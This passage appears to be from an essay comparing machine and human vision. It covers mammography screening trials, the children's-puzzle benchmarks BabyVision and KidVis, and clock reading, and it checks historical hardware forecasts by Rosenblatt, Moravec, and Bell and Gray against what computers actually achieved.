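Klein and colleagues tested this with ten networks and six exposure times from 8.3 to 267 milliseconds. People had 800 milliseconds to touch one of eight categories on a screen. Error consistency between people and networks stayed at or below 0.4 at every exposure, so slow, late thinking doesn't explain all of the differences. The networks and the early stages of human vision seem to process pictures differently.

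The experiment used pictures with added noise or blur because the networks would have been right at least 98.2 percent of the time on clear ones, leaving too few mistakes to compare. The result may not carry over to ordinary photographs, but it still means that equal scores are poor evidence of equal ability, because a machine may fail on a picture that any person finds easy. Klein and colleagues also cite earlier work in which more accurate networks were not necessarily more like people, and the differences depended more on a network's training data and goal than on its size.

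### Radiologists who use AI

When a person and a machine make different mistakes, each can catch some of the other's. Breast cancer screening is a large practical test of this, because in much of Europe two radiologists already read every mammogram so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other, an AI program scored the mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. One radiologist then read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

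| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had no more false alarms, and interim results had shown 44 percent less reading work for the radiologists. Cancers found between screenings were either missed at screening or grew quickly, and they tend to be more dangerous. They were 12 percent less common with AI, but a difference of that size could be chance. The share of cancers found at screening was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, mostly because screening with AI found 76 more cancers. If the AI group had had 93 cancers between screenings, like the other group, instead of 82, its share would still have been 78.4 percent. The trial was too short to rule out that some of the additional cancers were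 slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

A radiologist read every mammogram in both groups, so the trial didn't test whether the program alone reads them better than a person. It did show that the program's help improves mammogram reading, a highly skilled kind of human recognition, and reduces the time experts spend on it.

### Puzzles for young children

Machines have had more trouble with some visual tasks that children do easily. In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this with BabyVision, a set of 388 visual puzzles of 22 types. They based the puzzles on textbooks and developmental tests for children under 12, and left out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. In one puzzle, the solver follows a tangled line from a piece of rubbish to the right bin. In others, the solver counts stacked blocks, some of them hidden, or finds the piece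 that fits a gap.

Sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent. In January 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 34.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2 percent. Gemini solved only 20.5 percent of the block-counting puzzles, while the adults solved all of them.

Children took a shorter test of 20 puzzles, with 20 children in each age group. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes a chart of the results, in which three-year-olds average about 40 percent, Gemini 45, six-year-olds 65 and twelve-year-olds 88. The comparison is rough because Gemini beat the three-year-olds by about one puzzle and all the children came from a single school.

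Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn a picture into words before they reason about it. This fits the written reasoning they examined, in which Gemini described the route in sentences ("curves down", "goes left") and switched to another line where two crossed. A person follows the line with their eyes instead. Chen and colleagues also gave 280 related puzzles to three models that answer by drawing. The best solved 18.3 percent, and none solved a single maze. The scores on the two tests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that words aren't the whole problem and that the models also lacked something more basic than a way to express the answer.

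### Whether larger models see better

BabyVision tested Qwen3-VL models of several sizes, which allows a rough test of what size adds. The model with 4 billion weights scored 14.6 percent, the 8-billion model 13.1, the 32-billion model 17.4, and the 235-billion model 22.2. The largest model has 59 times as many weights as the smallest, but its error rate was only about 9 percent lower, at 77.8 percent compared with 85.4. Letting the largest model write out its reasoning added less than three percentage points to its score.

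In *KidVis*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on ten other kinds of visual task. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67.3 out of 100, while three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3. Qwen3-VL's score rose from 34.3 with 4 billion weights to 38.6 with 8 billion, then fell to 36.3 with 30 billion. *KidVis* calls this a "Scaling Law Paradox" and suggests that a larger model reasons too much about simple pictures and invents details.

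At least part of that drop has a simpler explanation. The 30-billion-weight model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than the 8-billion one, which uses all of its weights. The 235-billion model in BabyVision likewise uses only about 22 billion. Neither comparison therefore separates the effect of size from that of computation, and neither measures an exponent for the power law. They do give reason to doubt that adding weights was the quickest way to improve, and later results support that doubt. Qwen3.8-27B, which has fewer weights than either of the two largest models in BabyVision, scored 65.7 percent in August 2026.

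### BabyVision scores through 2026

Several developers published much higher scores during the year. Many of these scores came from models with a code tool, which let them write and run short programs while working on a picture, for example to enlarge a corner or measure an angle.

| Published | Model | Without a code tool | With a code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | – |
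| By June | Kimi K2.6 | 68.5% (tool use not stated) | – |
| July | Kimi K3 | – | 85.7% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 88.9% |
| July | Claude Fable 5 | – | 90.5% |
| August | Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| August | Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| | Adults | 94.1% | – |

The June score comes from the leaderboard site LLM Stats and the August scores from Qwen. The July scores appear in *Kimi K3*, the model card from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and in a table that the news site ProPakistani reprinted. Moonshot reported its competitors' results beside its own, but it ranked two of them above Kimi K3, so the table doesn't look slanted in its favour.

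Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5 percent, or about 37 wrong answers out of 388, compared with 23 for the average adult. The leading models almost closed the gap within six months when they had a code tool, but Qwen3.8-27B, without one, was still 28 points below adults. Adults solved the puzzles without software, whereas the models with the higher scores could measure as well as see. The comparison is therefore fair for judging whether a machine can solve the puzzles, but less fair for judging how well it sees.

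Better chips can't explain much of the fall in the best published error rate from 50.3 percent in January to 9.5 percent in July. Under the power law, this 5.3-fold reduction would take about 260 times as much computation if α is 0.3 and about 17 million times as much if α is 0.1. Chip performance per dollar rises by only 22 percent in six months at Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent a year.

The tool explains a large part, adding 20 points to Qwen3.8-27B's score with the same weights. Solving a maze shows why a short program can help so much. A standard search visits each white pixel at most once, so a picture of a million pixels takes perhaps 20 million instructions. The VAX-11/780 of 1977, at 1 MIPS, could have run them in about 20 seconds. Hardware had been fast enough for this part of the task for almost 50 years, but the models of early 2026 answered without such a program.

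How much a tool helps depends on how well the model uses it. Without the tool, Qwen3.7-Plus scored almost the same as Qwen3.8-27B, but it gained less than six points from using it. The newer Qwen3.8-27B had probably learned to use code on pictures more effectively. Some of the year's progress could also come from training for this particular test, since Chen and colleagues released it publicly and collected 1,400 more examples for training experiments.

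### Reading a clock

Reading a clock with hands also takes very little computation. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute and the hour hand half a degree. At 7:35 the minute hand is 210 degrees from the top and the hour hand is 227.5. Given both angles, a program needs only a couple of divisions to work out the time. The hard part is telling the hands apart and measuring their angles.

In September 2025 the researcher Alek Safar released ClockBench, a test with 180 specially drawn clocks, some with unusual numerals or mirrored faces. People read 89.1 percent of them correctly, while the best of 11 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3 percent. People's errors were typically about three minutes, and the best model's were about an hour. Once a model had read a clock correctly, it could usually add or subtract time, so the weakness was in the reading. By spring 2026 the best models read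 about half of the clocks correctly, still far fewer than people did.

Clock reading is also one of the ten tasks in *KidVis*. Wang and colleagues found that models gave approximate descriptions such as "pointing near 7" when the task needed an exact angle. On the group of tasks that includes clocks, jigsaws and spatial directions, GPT-5 scored 67.3 and the children 93.8. An approximate description is often enough to name an object, since a mug is still a mug at any angle, but misjudging a minute hand by 6 degrees gives the wrong minute. This may be why models that can identify thousands of things still misread clocks.

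### How much more looking helps

People who spent longer on ObjectNet pictures made far fewer mistakes, so a model that examines a picture repeatedly might improve too. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests this on scientific images. Models answer 161 questions about what an image shows, three times each, and can run code and inspect the image in detail. In November 2026 the best model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 64 percent of the questions correctly all three times.

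Models that did more inspection didn't reliably score higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 59, but Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. The more capable models tended to make fewer calls, and the cost per question varied almost a hundredfold between models. These comparisons are between different models, so each model might still do worse with less inspection.

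Artificial Analysis also found that many models could solve a similar number of questions at least once in three attempts, and that the top scorers differed in getting them right every time. Some of the weaker models' errors are therefore random and can be averaged out by repetition, so running these models more often would help if they could identify the correct answer. Walsh's objection still has some force for questions that a model gets wrong in all three attempts.

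### What developers credit

The model that did best in the ObjectNet tests had learned from pictures and text together, and its advantage over people depended on having a short list of answers to choose from. On BabyVision, the code tool is the clearest measured cause of improvement. Developers haven't published enough about their training to show how much of the improvement in clock reading, or on BabyVision without tools, came from more computation rather than better data.

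Moonshot AI is unusually direct in crediting computation for its model's improvement. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from large amounts of data practises particular tasks and is rewarded for success. According to Moonshot, each increase in computation at this stage brought "stable, predictable returns" across hundreds of fields. The results it highlights are for coding, science and office work, so they are only indirect evidence about vision.

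K3.1 Pro came out about three months after K3. At Epoch AI's rate, chip performance per dollar would have risen by about 10 percent in that time, so most of the extra computation had to come from using more chips or using them for longer.

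## What happened to earlier forecasts

Moonshot AI's evidence covers only a few months, but people have been forecasting machine perception since the 1950s. The dates given in many of those forecasts have passed, so we can check whether the hardware arrived on time and whether the expected abilities came with it.

### The perceptron and MIT's summer project

In July 1958 the US Navy showed the press the perceptron, a design by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt for a machine that would learn to tell shapes apart. The New York Times wrote that the Navy expected it to lead to computers that could walk, talk, see, write and be aware of their own existence.

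In *The Design of an Intelligent Automaton* (1958), Rosenblatt promised much less. The perceptron then existed only on paper and as a simulation on an IBM 704 computer, and its example task was to tell squares from circles. In theory, a version with 100 artificial neurons for each answer would be right 88.7 percent of the time after long training, and one with 500 would be right 99.8 percent of the time. Rosenblatt thought that perceptrons might eventually read handwriting and translate speech, but he told readers not to expect practical uses soon, because each artificial neuron first had to become at least 100 times cheaper.

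Components did become that much cheaper. By Moravec's figures, a transistor cost $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. But the perceptron also lacked a way to learn useful features. In the Mark I, which Rosenblatt's team demonstrated in 1960, fixed random wires connected 400 light sensors to 512 artificial neurons, and training changed only the connections from those neurons to the outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that if each neuron receives input from only a limited number of points, such machines can't solve some simple problems, like telling whether a figure is all in one piece. Machines with more layers that learn overcome many of these limits, but few researchers knew how to train them until the 1980s.

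The perceptron had few examples to learn from, too. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes film from the mid-1960s in which a researcher shows the perceptron slides of faces and flips a switch to tell it whether each answer is right. It classified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his long hair.

In *The Summer Vision Project*, Papert (1966) planned to build "a significant part of a visual system" at MIT in one summer. The schedule was very optimistic, although the goal was more modest than solving computer vision, which is how people often describe the project. In July, the summer workers were to analyse scenes of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August, they would move on to cigarette packs and batteries, then to tools and cups. The finished system would name objects by matching them with a list of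 known ones.

The programmers planned to write the descriptions by hand. They described a cylinder, for example, as having one smooth convex face and another bounded by two parallel lines and two curves. This works for a cylinder on a plain table, but a cup's outline changes with the viewing angle, and its handle may be hidden or in shadow. By 1968, Adolfo Guzman, a project member, had a program that could group the faces in a drawing of blocks into separate objects, but it needed clean line drawings. Programs could not reliably name tools and cups in ordinary photographs until the 2010s.

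### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec thought AI made little progress in these decades mainly because researchers' computers weren't getting faster. The table gives his account of the computers they used.

| Period | Typical computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a supercomputer of 1998 | Under 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | Under 1 MIPS |
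| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Almost none of the hundred-thousandfold growth in general computing power reached AI programs, because the speed of a computer also depends on how much its users spend:

speed of a computer = price-performance × money spent on that computer

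In AI, spending per computer fell about as fast as price-performance rose. At the 1990 price per MIPS, a laboratory that still spent $3 million on a machine would have gotten about 3,000 MIPS.

Moravec attributes the fall in spending to changes in funding. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government gave AI moderate support in case it suddenly succeeded. Military research money shrank at the end of the Vietnam War. Funding recovered somewhat in the early 1980s, but more groups were sharing it.

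In his reply to Hanson, Moravec added that AI never had enough money for a supercomputer, and that most of the few that existed went to weapons laboratories and codebreakers. Robotics groups tried to build cheap special-purpose machines instead. These typically took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same speed for less money. In 1992 Moravec tried to run a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so much time exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of the machine, as much as from two of the workstations on his desk.

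By 1990 researchers could buy 1 MIPS for $1,000 and had no reason to look for anything cheaper, so further improvements made their computers faster. The power available to AI programs rose from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 30 by 1994 and 500 by 1998, about nine doublings in eight years.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007) still disagreed that speed had been the problem, writing that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He thought that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. This view is hard to refute, because he could take any success that used a lot of computation as further evidence that ideas were missing.

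The two explanations also overlap. Moravec thought McCarthy's belief was a minor reason AI researchers had such slow computers, since generations of students learned from it that they didn't need faster ones. Slow computers also affected which ideas seemed worth trying. According to Moravec, the best vision programs at 1 MIPS were carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable numbers that learning set them better than a programmer could. Programs that read printed text changed in the same way between the late 1980s and the 1990s.

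### Bell and Gray's forecasts

Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, noticed that Gordon Bell's hardware forecasts had usually been too conservative and his software forecasts too optimistic. As head of research at Digital Equipment in 1975, Bell correctly predicted that a $1 million computer would cost $8,000 by 1997, but he didn't foresee that people would buy 100 million personal computers a year. In 1960 he gave up speech research because he thought useful progress would take 20 years, and it took almost twice as long.

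Their own hardware forecast was also conservative. They considered it safe to say that computers would become at least 100,000 times more powerful by 2047, assuming growth of only 16 percent a year after 2010. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a peak speed of 82.6 trillion operations a second, about 165,000 times the 500 MIPS of a typical AI researcher's computer in 1998. On this rough comparison, hardware reached their minimum 25 years early.

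Bell and Gray also estimated when a computer could render the film *Toy Story* as fast as people watch it. Each frame had taken seven hours on a 165-MIPS processor, and a film shows 24 frames a second:

7 × 3,600 × 24 × 165 MIPS ≈ 100 million MIPS

This happens to be Moravec's figure for the human brain, and Bell and Gray expected computers to reach it in about 2030.

The table shows some of the forecasts about abilities that they made or cited.

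| Forecast | Expected by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computers interpret simple spoken sentences (a Navy panel, 1969) | 1975 | In 1976 a Carnegie Mellon program did so with about 1,000 words |
| Voice input and output are in common use (the same panel) | 1978 | Talking to a phone became common in the 2010s |
| A production car drives itself (the subject of a bet by Bell) | 2003 | Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
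| Everything with electronics understands speech (Bell and Gray) | 2010 | Many appliances still don't |

The panel's forecast was off by only a year for the laboratory result but by more than 30 years for common use. A demonstration may work often enough to impress visitors but not reliably enough to sell. Moravec wrote in Scientific American that customers wanted mobile robots to run for six months without trouble, and routinely returned ones that worked perfectly for a month and then got lost or fell down stairs.

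### Moravec's ladder of vision tasks

In 1998 Moravec listed what computers of different speeds could see.

| Speed | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line or spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as guided missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a place |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

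The first three rows describe machines that already existed, so only the last two are forecasts. The 1,000-MIPS forecast was roughly right. By late 2007, Moravec's company, Seegrid, had sold its first dozen warehouse robots, which mapped their routes in three dimensions. The robots used about 5,000 MIPS and processed one view a second.

Home computers reached 10,000 MIPS in about 2008, but they couldn't reliably recognise everyday objects in clutter. The hardware was fast enough for at least part of the job. ShuffleNet, an efficient image classifier from 2017, needs about 80 million operations per picture, counting both multiplications and additions. A 10,000-MIPS computer could label more than 100 pictures a second with it, but nobody had such a program in 2008.

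Moravec's forecast about robots failed for a similar reason. He expected that by 2010 human-sized robots with about 20,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Some desktop computers already had 50,000 MIPS in 2008, but no such robot was on sale in 2010.

### AlexNet as a test

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the ImageNet contest. Their entry, which averaged the predictions of several networks, left the correct category out of its five guesses for 15.3 percent of the pictures. The next-best team's error rate was 26.2 percent.

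Most of AlexNet's design was decades old. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima described a network in which layers of small feature detectors repeat across the image. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network to read digits from ZIP codes, using about 7,300 examples. AlexNet was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs.

AlexNet also needed far more computation. It used about 0.7 billion multiplications per picture, each paired with an addition, and training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per picture as using the network. With 90 passes through the pictures, that comes to:

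0.7 billion × 2 × 3 × 1.28 million × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

| Computer | Speed | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher's computer, 1960 to 1990 | 1 MIPS | 16,000 years |
| AI researcher's computer, 1998 | 500 MIPS | 32 years |
| Home computer, 2008 | 10,000 MIPS | 19 months |
| AlexNet's two gaming cards | About 3 million MIPS at peak | 5 to 6 days in practice |

The two cards cost about $500 each when new. Smithsonian magazine likewise credits graphics chips and the internet's vast supply of pictures and text with making neural networks useful.

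We can judge how much each ingredient contributed from cases where one was missing. The other teams in 2012 had the same photographs and could have bought the same graphics cards, but they used different methods. The best error rate had fallen only from 28 percent in the 2010 contest to 26 percent in 2011, so the dataset alone had brought little progress.

A smaller dataset was enough for a narrower task. In 2011 a team at Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland trained networks of this older type on graphics cards to recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. With about 39,000 training pictures, the networks got 99.46 percent right, while people averaged 98.84 percent. This supports Schmidhuber's 2006 forecast that faster computers would make some hard recognition tasks easy without fundamentally new algorithms.

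AlexNet used some newer ideas. Simpler artificial neurons let it learn several times faster, and a technique called dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, kept it from memorising the pictures. Its designers also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph. Without these measures, the network overfitted badly even with 1.2 million photographs. A network of this size would therefore have been of little use with the few thousand pictures in earlier collections.

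Hardware seems to have determined the decade in which this could happen, since no researcher could wait 32 years for a result, but it explains the exact year less well. A gaming card from 2008 already had more than half the speed of AlexNet's cards, though less memory. The final delay had more to do with data, since ImageNet appeared in 2009 and its contest began in 2010, and with how few researchers thought large neural networks were worth trying.

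In 1998, Hanson asked Moravec whether machines would acquire knowledge as fast as hardware improved. For ImageNet, the knowledge came from tens of thousands of people hired over the internet to label photographs. Cheap computers helped create the internet, but the labelling was human work that didn't get faster as chips improved.

AlexNet also allows a rough test of McCarthy's view. A 1-MIPS computer would take about 23 minutes to label one picture with AlexNet and 80 seconds with ShuffleNet. Both are much too slow for a robot, but a program that could name everyday objects in 80 seconds would have been a triumph in 1977. So McCarthy was partly right that programmers lacked ideas. But they would also have had to train the program. Even EfficientNet-B0, which reaches AlexNet's accuracy with a 44th of the training compute, would have taken about 360 years to train on that computer. McCarthy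 could reply that an undiscovered method might avoid all this training, and we can't rule that out.

Go was another of McCarthy's examples. In 2007 he called computers' weakness at the game scandalous, and he thought people played better because they divide the board into parts and analyse each separately. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating a top professional might take another ten years. AlphaGo did it in less than two, using networks similar to those that recognise images. Bell and Gray's observation that software forecasts are too optimistic was therefore less reliable after 2012.

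### The $1,000 computer

Moravec's main hardware forecast was that a $1,000 computer would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He had estimated that speed by scaling up from the retina. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, it equals 100 trillion operations a second. The table compares the peak speeds and launch prices of Nvidia's gaming cards.

| Card | Year | Trillion operations a second | Launch price | Trillion operations a second per $1,000, in 1998 dollars |
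|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 280 | 2008 | 0.93 | $649 | 2 |
| RTX 3080 | 2020 | 29.8 | $699 | 68 |
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 82.6 | $1,599 | 93 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 104.8 | $1,999 | 103 |

By this measure, the forecast came true in 2025. Under Grace's conversion, which lowers the target to about 30 trillion, it came true by 2020. The table leaves out the price of the rest of the computer, and shops have often charged well over the launch price for the RTX 5090. But at the long-term rate of improvement for graphics chips, doubling the price would delay the date by only about two and a half years, so the forecast still looks roughly right.

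However, it holds only for programs that can run in parallel. Moravec based his MIPS figures on benchmarks that represent ordinary programs, and the main processor of a desktop computer in the early 2020s ran at very roughly a million MIPS, a hundredth of his target. Recognition runs well on a graphics card, so the card's higher figure is more relevant here.

Moravec didn't expect graphics chips to bring computers to human-level performance. The quantum-interference components he was counting on never replaced the transistor. In 1998 one commentator suggested that specialised chips might bring human-level hardware sooner. Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example of their benefits, but thought the advantage might be "fleeting". The advantage lasted because millions of people bought graphics cards to play games, and those sales paid for new designs every year or two.

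Moravec also lost some confidence in his date. In the Scientific American article, which went online in 2009, he wrote that home computers were still 10,000 times too slow and would need another 20 or 30 years, which moved the date to between about 2028 and 2038. Grace checked the forecast in 2015 and found no evidence of the slowdown that seemed to have prompted this change. Computing cost about three times as much as Moravec's original graph implied, which is close for an extrapolation made 18 years earlier. His starting point in 2008 was also too low for parallel work, because the GTX 280 was already about 100 times as fast as the home computer he described.

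Kurzweil's hardware forecast was less accurate. He expected $1,000 in 2023 to buy over 200 times the speed that the RTX 4090 offers for that price, adjusted for inflation. His allowance for neuron calculations needing less computation accounts for much of that difference, but his doubling times of a year or less were too short. The doubling time for graphics cards was closer to two and a half years.

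### What the machines could do when the hardware arrived

Supercomputers were the first computers to reach the estimated speed of the brain, and they did so within the dates Bostrom had predicted. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed his lower estimate, 10¹⁴ operations a second, in 2005, and IBM's Summit passed his higher one, 10¹⁷, in 2018. Neither machine led to human-level perception. Their owners used them mostly for scientific simulations, as Moravec had predicted for supercomputers in general, so this isn't a fair test of what that much computing could do for vision.

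Naming objects took much less computing power than the 100 million MIPS Moravec estimated for a whole brain. AlexNet's two graphics cards had about 3 percent of that. The 2015 winner of the ImageNet contest had an error rate of 3.6 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for a researcher who had practised on the categories. Machines therefore matched a person on this task about ten years before a $1,000 graphics card reached Moravec's figure.

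Other visual tasks are still difficult on hardware that fast. The weights of Qwen3.8-27B take up about 14 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each, so the model fits on an RTX 4090 with 24 gigabytes of memory. Even uncompressed, the model scores well below adults on BabyVision when it has no code tool. But no model available when the card came out in 2022 could have come close to that score, so better software has made the same hardware much better at seeing. Moravec had allowed about ten years for a delay of this kind.
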